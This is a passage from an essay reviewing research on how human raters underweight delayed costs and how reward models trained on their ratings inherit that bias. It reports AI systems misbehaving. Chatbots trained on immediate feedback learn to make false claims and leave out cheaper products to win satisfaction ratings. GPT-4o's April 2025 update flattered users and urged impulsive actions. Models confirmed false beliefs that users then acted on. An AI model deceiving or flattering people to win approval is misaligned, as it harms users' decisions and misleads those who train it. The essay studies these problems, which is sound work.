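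Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight works better the further it extends. If raters see N periods of consequences, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

δ^(N+1) × R / (1 − δ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible outcome in one period. Suppose R is one hour of work a week and δ is 0.9 a week. The largest possible error is 9 hours with no hindsight, 3.9 hours with eight weeks of it and 0.6 hours with six months. But a δ of 0.9 a week describes an extremely impatient person. At 0.99 a week, eight weeks of hindsight reduces the limit only from 99 hours to 91. The guarantee is therefore weakest for patient users, who care most about what happens after the hindsight ends.

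In the shopping task, a shop offers three versions of a product, such as a television. Each has a price and eight features, which the chatbot can see and the customer can't. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and can buy one of the three or nothing. Some descriptions don't specify a feature, so the honest answer is sometimes that the chatbot doesn't know.

Liang and colleagues measure the outcome by the customer's *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

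### Training on simulated hindsight

For their training data, Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of human raters. The model simulated customers who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. In one version, the customer chose the better shop straight after the conversations. In another, called *partial hindsight*, the customer first found out whether the purchase met the requirement. In a third, *oracle hindsight*, the customer got full information about the outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons per task for training.

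They then trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, which means customers would have done better to buy nothing. When it learned from feedback given with partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

Those figures come from an online method, in which the chatbot keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. Immediate feedback did less damage with an offline method, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. True utility in that case was −0.51. Online training may be more harmful because it gives the chatbot more chances to learn which claims please customers. The researchers found similar patterns when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

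The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model predicted the outcomes, online training still produced a true utility of 0.12. But partial hindsight did not show customers what the chatbot had left out. In one example, two dishwashers met the customer's requirement, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A customer who learns only that the purchase works has no reason to complain about a cheaper one they never heard of. Similarly, users of AI-written code have no reason to complain if a better version existed but they never saw it.

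To check that the simulated customers resembled real ones, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten, and the model's actions, such as buying a product or leaving the shop, matched people's with 95% accuracy. But ten scenarios are a small sample, and the comparison did not test whether the model and the participants discounted the future in the same way.

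### Two hundred people and two ratings

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained either on immediate feedback or on partial hindsight. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on those returns.

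| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery-time rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally at delivery, but in hindsight they rated the one trained on immediate feedback more than a point lower. If the hindsight gap shows how much the difference in outcomes mattered to customers, that difference had a total weight w of about zero in their delivery-time ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, delivery-time ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility.

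Discounting cannot explain the fall from 3.74 to 2.65, because half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes. The product was no closer in time at the second rating than at the first. The only change was that participants had learned that a chatbot had given them false information or left something out. This strongly supports the misprediction view.

The change in wording to ask about long-term satisfaction probably doesn't explain the lower ratings, because customers of the other chatbot answered the same two questions and their average rating hardly changed. Levine and colleagues had suspected a similar wording effect in studies of the impact bias. A more serious limitation is that nobody received a television. Participants had just learned that a product failed a requirement the researchers had given them, and they may have felt they were expected to give a lower rating.

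The result may also exaggerate what raters miss in ordinary work. This chatbot had learned to make false claims to customers, whereas a developer looking at change A may only lack information. An experienced developer can estimate the repair time from similar changes, but a customer who believes a false claim about 8K resolution has no reason to allow for an error.

The experiment can't test present bias, because it had no delay. It also provides little evidence about judging on behalf of others, since every participant had the same role. Participants did lower their ratings over a television they would never own, but, as in the Cologne experiment, the researchers had shown them the outcome.

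### Half a million thumbs

In everyday use, the closest thing to a hindsight rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a conversation in which the user says what happened next. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from late 2024 to late 2025. They used language models to read the transcripts and look for three ways in which an answer might undermine a user's own judgment:

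- It could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are following them.
- It could replace the user's moral judgment, for example by declaring a partner "toxic".
- It could take over a personal decision, for example by writing a break-up message for the user to send.

The researchers graded each risk from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

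Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held across topics. The share was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-up than average.

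In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users who had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Most still expressed those beliefs instead of regret. They had experienced some of the consequences without recognising that a bad answer had caused them. Asking such users for a rating two months later would not help, because a later rating reflects hindsight only if the rater has discovered the mistake.

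The low ratings from regretful users are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, which partly selected for users who were already unhappy. They also compared ratings from different people, who may have differed in many other ways, rather than ratings from the same users before and after they acted on the conversation.

The feedback has other limits. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers could not follow users across conversations, so someone who regretted a message but never mentioned it in that chat would still count as satisfied. Anthropic adds in its summary that people who leave feedback may not be typical, and that they are more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. Signs of regretted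 or otherwise misaligned action appeared in only about 18 of every 100,000 conversations in the larger sample.

The continued satisfaction of users with false beliefs fits the misprediction view. The regret could support either misprediction or present bias. Sending an angry message brings relief now and trouble later, so a present-biased user might send it despite expecting the trouble. Some users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition, which suggests that they had doubts at the time. But they may have thought that Claude's forecast was better than theirs, which would be a misprediction. The data cannot test the third view, because these users were rating help with their own lives. (Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.)

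### Students who rate their teachers

For decades, universities have asked students to rate teachers at the end of a course, before the students take the more advanced courses that depend on it. Researchers usually can't fairly compare those ratings with later results, because good students may choose certain teachers and weak students may avoid the advanced courses.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by studying 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students to introductory calculus teachers at random and required everyone to take the follow-on courses in mathematics and engineering. All sections had the same syllabus and exams. Each teacher marked one exam question for the whole course, so a generous teacher couldn't raise just their own students' grades.

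Carrell and West estimated each teacher's effect on students' results in introductory calculus and, separately, on the same students' results in later courses. A teacher who was one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding results by about 5% of a standard deviation. In introductory calculus, that is about 0.6% of the available marks.

However, teachers who did more for students' results in the current course tended to do less for their results in later ones. When Carrell and West ranked the teachers on both effects, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. Students' ratings of how well a teacher had helped them learn had a correlation of 0.36 with the current-course ranking and −0.31 with the later-course ranking. The teacher who did least for students' later results came sixth in the student ratings.

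Carrell and West conclude that students punish teachers who promote deep learning. Their correlations also fit a milder explanation, in which students reward good current results and give later ones almost no weight. If ratings depended only on current results and on things unrelated to later results, they would still have a correlation of about 0.36 × −0.68 = −0.24 with later results, because teachers who improved current results tended to do worse on later ones. The actual correlation is only slightly lower, at −0.31, so the milder explanation could account for most of the apparent punishment.

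Both explanations depend on noisy rankings. When Carrell and West directly estimated the relationship between teachers' effects on the current course and on later courses, it was still negative but not significantly different from zero. Students of less experienced teachers did better in the current course, and students of more experienced teachers did better in later ones. Carrell and West can only speculate about why, but less experienced teachers may have kept closely to the exam while more experienced ones taught more broadly.

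These students took the later courses themselves, so the third view does not apply to them. Present bias could contribute, because a demanding teacher makes them work harder now for a benefit in a later term. But a student with a β of 0.75 who foresaw the benefit and cared about it would still give it most of its weight. If students in fact gave it almost no weight in their ratings, they probably couldn't tell which teaching would help them later, or didn't much care about some of the compulsory courses. Nobody asked them to rate the calculus teacher again after the later courses, so the study can't show whether hindsight would have changed their minds.

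### People who took AI advice, two or three weeks later

Two recent experiments followed users of AI advice long enough for some costs to appear. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted all the participants again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

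By the follow-up, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. They were no less likely to follow it when it was hard to reverse, time-consuming or had serious consequences. Immediately after the chat, their well-being was slightly lower than that of people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether following the advice had made them feel better. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition had become noticeably more anxious or depressed, with little difference between those who had received advice and those who had talked about hobbies.

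No delayed cost appeared, but the experiment made one less likely because a second AI system screened every answer and replaced any it judged harmful, and most participants had fairly ordinary problems. Three weeks may also be too short to discover that a career change was a mistake. Because the advice did no measurable harm on average, the study cannot show whether participants would have discounted a harm, or why.

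In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did find a small delayed negative effect. They assigned 1,364 people in the United States to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI system in 12 sessions. One system was *sycophantic*, meaning it affirmed whatever the user thought, one was neutral, and one challenged the user. The fourth group had no sessions. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement might do harm.

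Users of the sycophantic system felt more understood than other users, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. These differences lasted all three weeks, but during that time users of the sycophantic system also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral system, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that other people seemed less satisfying by comparison, because users felt almost as well understood by the AI system as by them.

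The harm to participants' social lives was small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, participants' ratings did not reflect a harm that was already building up when they gave them. In the shopping experiment, participants received new information but no time passed. Here three weeks passed, but nobody told participants that their social lives had become less satisfying than those of the neutral group, and they had no easy way to find out.

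This fits the misprediction view, since users cannot consider an effect they haven't noticed. Present bias may also have contributed, because affirmation feels good immediately. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three systems, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. This shows that they valued how the conversation felt. To find out whether they were present-biased, the researchers would have had to tell them about the later cost before they chose. Neither experiment can test the third view, because all participants were discussing their own problems.

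### AI-written code after delivery

Studies of code measure delayed costs more directly, in repair work and computing bills, but they do not compare those costs with ratings. They are still relevant because a high rating given at delivery is a mistake only if the work has later costs that the rater overlooked.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how using an AI assistant to write code affects the developers who later change it. Their experiment had 151 participants, almost all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without, and AI assistance reduced the median completion time by 31%. The researchers then randomly assigned each developer in a second group one of these solutions to extend without AI help. These developers took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest, and the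 quality of their work did not differ significantly.

That result resembles change A without the repair, so a developer who gave the AI assistant a high rating at delivery would have been right. But the second group did only a single task in an unfamiliar codebase, and the experiment did not test the code with a growing database or over a year of updates. It also took place in late 2024, before coding agents that write whole changes by themselves were common.

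*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) tracked real projects over several months and counted later changes to files written by AI agents and by people. During the first month, developers changed the AI-written files about half as often as the human-written ones. Maintenance declined over the next three months but never stopped, and the changes to AI-written files were smaller. This is some evidence that AI-written code doesn't need a large amount of later repair, but it isn't conclusive, because developers also leave a file alone when it is unimportant or when nobody understands it well enough to improve it.

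*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) describes a cost that builds more slowly. AI-written code needed more rounds of automated checks before release than human-written code, but developers were less likely to undo the change once it was in use. Its computing costs grew faster, though. By early 2026, they had reached about 1.31 times their starting level for functions written mostly by AI, and 1.25 times for those written mostly by people. Nobody gets a bug report when a function uses 5% more computing time than it needs, so a developer could go on approving such code for years. The employer usually bears the cost, so even a developer who knew about it might give it little weight.

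Other research suggests that AI tools may make code harder to change over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined open-source projects that used Cursor, an AI code editor, and found faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. Complex code is usually harder to change, but complexity does not measure the hours developers later lose. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that most studies examine the quality of AI-written code at one point in time and do not track how technical debt accumulates across releases.

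These results cannot distinguish between the three views, because the researchers did not record what developers thought of the code at delivery or what problems they expected. The results do show that an average can be misleading in either direction. A rater who expects every AI-written change to need a long repair will be too harsh on most of them. But a few changes can cause weeks of work even when average maintenance is low, and a rater who approves everything will approve those too.

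## Whether preference data and reward models inherit the discount

One rating does little harm if the rater overlooks a repair. But developers turn many thousands of ratings into a training target, so the same oversight could affect every answer the finished chatbot writes. A reward model fitted in the usual way inherits the raters' discount without correcting it.

### What the reward model learns

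Suppose a rater values an output at

b − w × c

where b is its immediate benefit, c is its expected delayed cost, and w is the total weight the rater gives that cost. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A chosen) = logistic(κ × [(b_A − b_B) − w × (c_A − c_B)])

The logistic function converts any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. κ is label consistency: a rater with a κ of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high κ almost always picks the option they value more.

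The scores that best predict these choices are κ × (b − w × c), plus a constant that cancels out of every comparison. The reward model therefore learns the discounted later cost, w × c, instead of c. High accuracy on new ratings doesn't show that the model counts later costs properly, because the new ratings contain the same discount.

In the code example, where change A saves 2.5 hours but leads to an expected 3 hours of repair later, raters with a κ of 1 per hour and a w of 0.74 choose A 57% of the time. If they gave the repair its full weight, they would choose A 38% of the time.

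Training can magnify a majority as small as 57%. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as one of the three parts of the method. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(score gap/λ). The score gap here is 0.27, so with λ at 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to write either version would end up writing A 94% of the time.

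### The parts of w

Each of the three views explains a different part of the total weight:

w = f × a × βδ^t

Here f is the chance that the rater foresees the cost, and misprediction lowers this chance. The factor a is the weight the rater gives to whoever bears the cost, relative to whoever gets the benefit, and it falls when raters judge on behalf of someone else. The factor βδ^t is the discount for delay.

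Suppose a user has a 0.3 chance of foreseeing the repair, will have to do it themselves, and has a β of 0.75. Eight weeks of ordinary discounting lowers the 0.75 only to 0.74, so w is 0.3 × 1 × 0.74, or about 0.22. A reward model trained on such ratings favours any output that adds less than about 4.5 hours of later work (1/0.22) for each hour it saves now. The table compares this user with other raters. For the annotators, it uses the β of 0.97 that people showed when dividing a stranger's work, and the illustrative weight of 0.4 for later work that the rating scales don't cover.

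| Rater | f | a | βδ^t | w | Later hours accepted per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who foresees the cost | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| User who usually misses it | 0.3 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| The same user without present bias | 0.3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Annotator who foresees the cost | 1 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Annotator who usually misses it | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8.7 |

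The parts multiply, so moderate shortfalls combine into a large one. With these figures, removing the user's present bias would lower the limit from 4.5 hours to 3.4, while giving them perfect foresight would lower it to 1.3.

The limit of 4.5 hours assumes that every rater counts part of the cost. Raters may instead count either all of it or none. For example, three in ten might spot a fragile dependency while the other seven see no problem. The next table shows how the share of votes for a change that saves 2.5 hours varies as the later cost rises, again with a κ of 1 per hour.

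| How raters treat the later cost | Cost of 3 hours | Cost of 12 hours | Cost of 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give it full weight | 38% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| All count 22% of it | 86% | 46% | 1% |
| Three in ten count 74% of it, the rest miss it | 82% | 65% | 65% |

In the last row, the change keeps its majority however long the later repair takes, because the raters who see no problem outvote the ones who do. A reward model fitted to these votes would score a change that needs a 30-hour repair no lower than one that needs a 12-hour repair. Throwing out the judgments that differ most from the others, as NVIDIA's researchers did, could make the majority even larger.

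### Why more raters do not help

Collecting more ratings removes random error but not a bias that raters share. If each rater has a 57% chance of choosing change A when change B is better, a majority of five raters will choose A 62% of the time, a majority of 101 raters 91% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always.

Averaging helps when raters err in opposite directions. If half of them count the repair at 50% of its hours and the rest count it at 150%, the average w is 1 and the reward model learns to count roughly the full hours. Projection bias may partly cancel out this way, since busy and quiet days distort forecasts in opposite directions. Present bias doesn't cancel out. In the Berkeley experiment, 29% of participants were biased towards the future, but the average β was still below 1.

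Averaging labellers' ratings does not remove a preference they share, such as one for longer answers. Lambert notes that training models to match the average preferences of many labellers tends to make the models more verbose, even though some users would prefer shorter answers.

### Costs that leave no trace in the text

A reward model receives only the request and the answer, so it can learn about a later cost only from features of the text that tend to accompany that cost. For example, a missing database index is visible in the code. The reward model can't learn about the problem from the votes of raters who overlook it, but it could from the votes of better-informed raters.

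Other costs depend on events outside the text, such as whether the company doubles its customers or a supplier withdraws a library. Even if raters had seen every outcome, the reward model could learn from them only the average repair time for changes that look alike. The chatbot might learn to avoid changes of that kind, but the reward model could not identify which ones would fail.

When ratings ignore a delayed problem, training makes it more common only if avoiding it would sacrifice something raters can see. Training won't discourage durable code that has no visible drawback. But if handling rare errors makes code harder to read, and raters prefer readable code, training will favour leaving the error handling out.

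### The training algorithm's own discount

The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning applies to steps in the training task, which have no fixed relation to days or weeks, so it need not make a model short-sighted about delayed costs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most training of language models on human feedback treats a response as a single decision, which leaves no later step to discount.

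Engineers can also treat each token, a word or fragment of a word, as a step. With a γ of 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-token answer would count for less than 1% of its full value at the first token. That would change which parts of the answer get credit for the reward, but the discount would cover only the seconds the chatbot spends writing, and any repair comes long after that. Leaving γ at 1, as is common, removes this discount but still doesn't account for the repair, which was never part of the reward.

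γ would matter if engineers trained an AI agent on a simulated project that continued into the maintenance period. If 2,000 steps separated a quick fix from its repair, a γ of 0.999 would reduce the repair to 14% of its cost. Even then, γ could not imitate present bias. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that γ imposes exponential discounting, and that a single number can be too restrictive to describe preferences about time.

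### Inferring what raters would want without the bias

If ratings understate later costs, developers might try to work out what raters would have chosen with better foresight and no present bias. Researchers who knew the hours saved (b) and the hours of repair (c) for many outputs could measure how much an extra hour saved raises an output's chance of being preferred, and how much an extra hour of repair lowers it. Dividing the second effect by the first gives w.

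Transport researchers estimate the value of travel time in much the same way, from how people trade time against money when choosing a route. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on such choices, warns that this ratio is meaningful only under certain conditions, including that nothing omitted from the data varies with time or cost. For example, if quick fixes tend to come with friendlier explanations, raters will seem to care less about repairs than they do. The review adds that when the data omit relevant facts, a learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

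Even a correct estimate of w doesn't show which factors produced it. A w of 0.3 could mean that raters foresee only three in ten repairs, care little about whoever does the repairs, or are extremely present-biased.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separated two similar effects by fitting a model to the decisions that language models made in games about shared resources. One parameter measures how much an agent discounts later rounds, and another measures how often it fails to look beyond the current round at all. The two can produce different patterns, as in the table of votes above, where a steady discount eventually turned raters against a costly change but missing the cost altogether did not.

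That approach works best when researchers know the payoffs in every round, as they do in games, but preference data don't record the hours later spent on repairs. If researchers found that 65% of raters approved a change regardless of how much repair work it later required, those raters might have missed the repair work, or foreseen it and not cared who would do it.

### Learning from a walk to lunch

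Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer preferences, beliefs and discounting together. Their data were the routes of simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. One of them, Alice, heads for a vegetarian café but turns off on the way to eat at a doughnut shop. Another branch is closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whether she wanted doughnuts or the café. It makes sense if she is a naive hyperbolic discounter who set out for the café and gave in to temptation when she got near the shop. Beth, a sophisticated discounter with similar tastes, takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop.

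Evans and colleagues' program models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route and uses this to infer which explanations are most probable.

In one test, a person took three walks, eating doughnuts on two and going to the café on one. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as random error. The program, which allows for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% agreed. Allowing for temptation can therefore reverse the usual conclusion, but both figures are close to an even split.

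Evans and colleagues also asked 71 people to explain one of the two original routes without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences scored higher than those based on time inconsistency, both among these people and in the program. Raters' choices could have the same competing explanations, but there is less evidence to decide between them. Alice's detour suggests temptation because it shows where she was going before she changed her mind, whereas preference data record only the final choice. Asking a developer a month ahead which version they want would also record the earlier preference.

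### A limit that more data cannot remove

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that even unlimited data on a person's behaviour can leave their preferences ambiguous. They assume that the observer also knows exactly how the person discounts and how consistently the person chooses, and has to infer only the reward, meaning how much the person values each outcome when it happens.

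They show that for nearly any task that ends after a limited number of steps, and for any true reward, some other reward would produce exactly the same behaviour in that person. But the two rewards would produce different behaviour in someone who discounted the next step by a different amount. The result covers naive people, sophisticated people and people who always stick to their first plan. A present-biased rater discounts the next step by βδ and an unbiased one by δ, so the problem arises whenever β is below 1.

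In the code example, suppose a developer knows that a rater's β is 0.75, and ignores δ because it barely matters over eight weeks. The rater prefers change A by the equivalent of a quarter of an hour. Perhaps A saves 2.5 hours now and adds 3 hours of work later, since 2.5 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.25. Or perhaps it saves a quarter of an hour now and adds no work later. The rater would vote the same way in both cases, but an unbiased person would reject A in the first and accept it in the second. Even knowing β exactly, the developer can't tell which case is true.

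Similar ambiguity exists for people who discount exponentially. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, even when the discount factor is known and however rich the data. This is less of a problem if the AI system discounts as the person does, because all of those rewards then lead to the same behaviour. It becomes a problem when the developer wants to remove the person's bias.

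Skalse and Abate prove that a misleading alternative exists, but they don't prove that a learning algorithm would learn it. They also study behaviour over a sequence of steps, whereas most preference data consist of single comparisons. In the code example, a time sheet would resolve the ambiguity by showing how many hours of work each change saved and added. Developers who want to correct for discounting therefore need to measure delayed costs as well as collect more ratings.

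### A preference model and risky advice

The algebra shows what should happen if raters discount later costs. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues, without algebra, that developers who collect feedback during an interaction implicitly train their systems for immediate approval. Evidence from trained models is much scarcer. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained with and without hindsight show that a model can pick up raters' lack of foresight, but no time passed in that experiment.

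Anthropic had trained a reward model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues, who call it a preference model, tested whether it encouraged answers that could undermine a user's own judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited such answers, for example by ending with a claim to confirm or a decision to make. A smaller model, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced the unwanted behaviour.

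Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, this time without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 classified them. Sharma and colleagues used *best-of-N sampling*, taking N answers and keeping the one the preference model scored highest. Raising N selects more strongly for high scores. The share of answers that took over the user's judgment should therefore rise with N if the preference model favors them, and fall if it scores them lower than other answers. The share barely changed.

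This result is milder than the thumbs-up data from real users would suggest, since users rated such conversations above average. But a flat line means only that b − w × c was about the same for both kinds of answer. The preference model's scores might reflect no immediate benefit from the risky answers and no weight on their later costs, or a benefit and just enough weight on the costs to cancel it out.

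The experiment can't isolate discounting for delay because it didn't vary when the harm would occur. A false belief can do harm immediately, and a badly chosen message might do harm within minutes. The researchers also selected conversations that were not typical of real use, and found that their classifier sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. Human ratings are only one influence on such models. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often add synthetic training data based on written principles, which could make up for some of what raters overlook.

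### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of a company blaming a model's behaviour on short-term feedback. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory, fresher data, and the extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

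Adding a new signal can lower the total weight on later costs without anyone changing the old signal. In a hypothetical case, a primary signal gives later costs a w of 0.8, and users' thumbs ratings give them a w of 0.1. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total reward, and both signals measure immediate benefits on the same scale, the combined w is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The limit rises from 1.25 later hours per hour saved to about 1.7.

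OpenAI's checks before the release partly had the same problem. Its A/B tests gave the new model to a small group of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. If users' immediate reactions give too little weight to a cost, a test based on those reactions will miss it too.

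In its first account, OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That could mean that users were present-biased and enjoyed praise despite expecting it to harm them later. It could equally mean that they didn't realise the praise was unreliable, or that they liked it and suffered no later cost. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so its accounts don't show how much that signal contributed. The problem was also obvious within days, when the company looked at how the model behaved across many users, whereas a cost that takes eight weeks to appear would be harder to catch.

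### Time preferences of AI judges

Language models now make many of the comparisons that developers once bought from people. An AI judge is cheap and its checking doesn't decline with fatigue, but if one model makes all the comparisons, they all share its biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes how AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, favour longer answers, and overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is correct. The third bias is the most relevant to later costs, because a judge that checks only whether the code works today will choose change A.

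Studies of how language models weigh the future have mostly used choices about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum in one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve badly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. *Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish that, because a hyperbola with a high discount rate falls very steeply in the first few weeks.

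Measured discount rates (k) do suggest that language models are patient. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found rates below 0.005 a day, between three and eight times lower than the human rate. At 0.005, a sum eight weeks away keeps 78% of its value, compared with 58% at the human rate. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models a questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The models' median rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006 a day, at which a sum eight weeks away keeps between 98% and 75% of its value.

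These preferences are not stable, though. Ozer and Nti asked the same questions again after telling the models that they were under pressure. In a new conversation, this wording made k 2.8 times as high on average, although three of the seven models didn't change. When the same wording followed a first set of answers, k became 12.6 times as high. For a model that started at 0.001 a day, that increase would reduce the weight at eight weeks from 0.95 to 0.59. Ozer and Nti suggest that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A developer who rewords an AI judge's instructions could therefore unintentionally change how it treats later costs.

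Some models may not have a consistent time preference. The main analysis in *Utility Engineering* excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delays and rewards in the orderly way that discounting requires.

*Temporal Preference Concepts* also tested whether models could use a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. They were told that the outcome would be assessed within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones answered correctly at least 95% of the time. A judge that makes this kind of mistake could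 misjudge an eight-week repair even if it has no bias towards the present.

A questionnaire about money may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict how language models behaved in games, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another. Their tests covered fairness, other people's payoffs and the environment rather than time, but tests of patience could have the same weakness.

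None of these studies asked models to rate work that would cause trouble later. Like a paid annotator, an AI judge neither gets the free afternoon nor has to do the repair, so a low discount rate for money is weak evidence about its w. It matters more whether the judge detects the need for repair and whether its instructions tell it to take that into account. If developers trained the judge on human ratings, it may also have learned the human w, and could pass it on to the next model without any person rating the work.

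## What removes the discount, and which experiment would identify its cause

Developers could change how they collect ratings or correct the ratings afterwards. The three views differ on which changes to collection would work, so trying those changes would also help explain the discount.

| Remedy | Main cost | If raters are present-biased | If raters mispredict | If raters judge for someone else |
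|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again after weeks | Long wait, lost raters | Works for users | Works once raters know what happened | Does little, since annotators never see the result |
| Show likely outcomes first | A simulator that can predict repairs | Saves checking but leaves the discount for delay | Works | Works only if raters treat outcomes as part of the job |
| State the later cost and its date | Somebody has to know the cost | Saves checking but leaves the discount for delay | Works | Works only if raters treat the cost as part of the job |
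| Commit to criteria in advance | Training and planning time | Works | Works for problems that the criteria name | Works if the criteria cover later work |
| Give raters a stake | Tracking repairs, late payments | Works partly, since the reward is also delayed | Encourages checking but can't reveal hidden problems | Works |

### Asking again, or showing the consequences first

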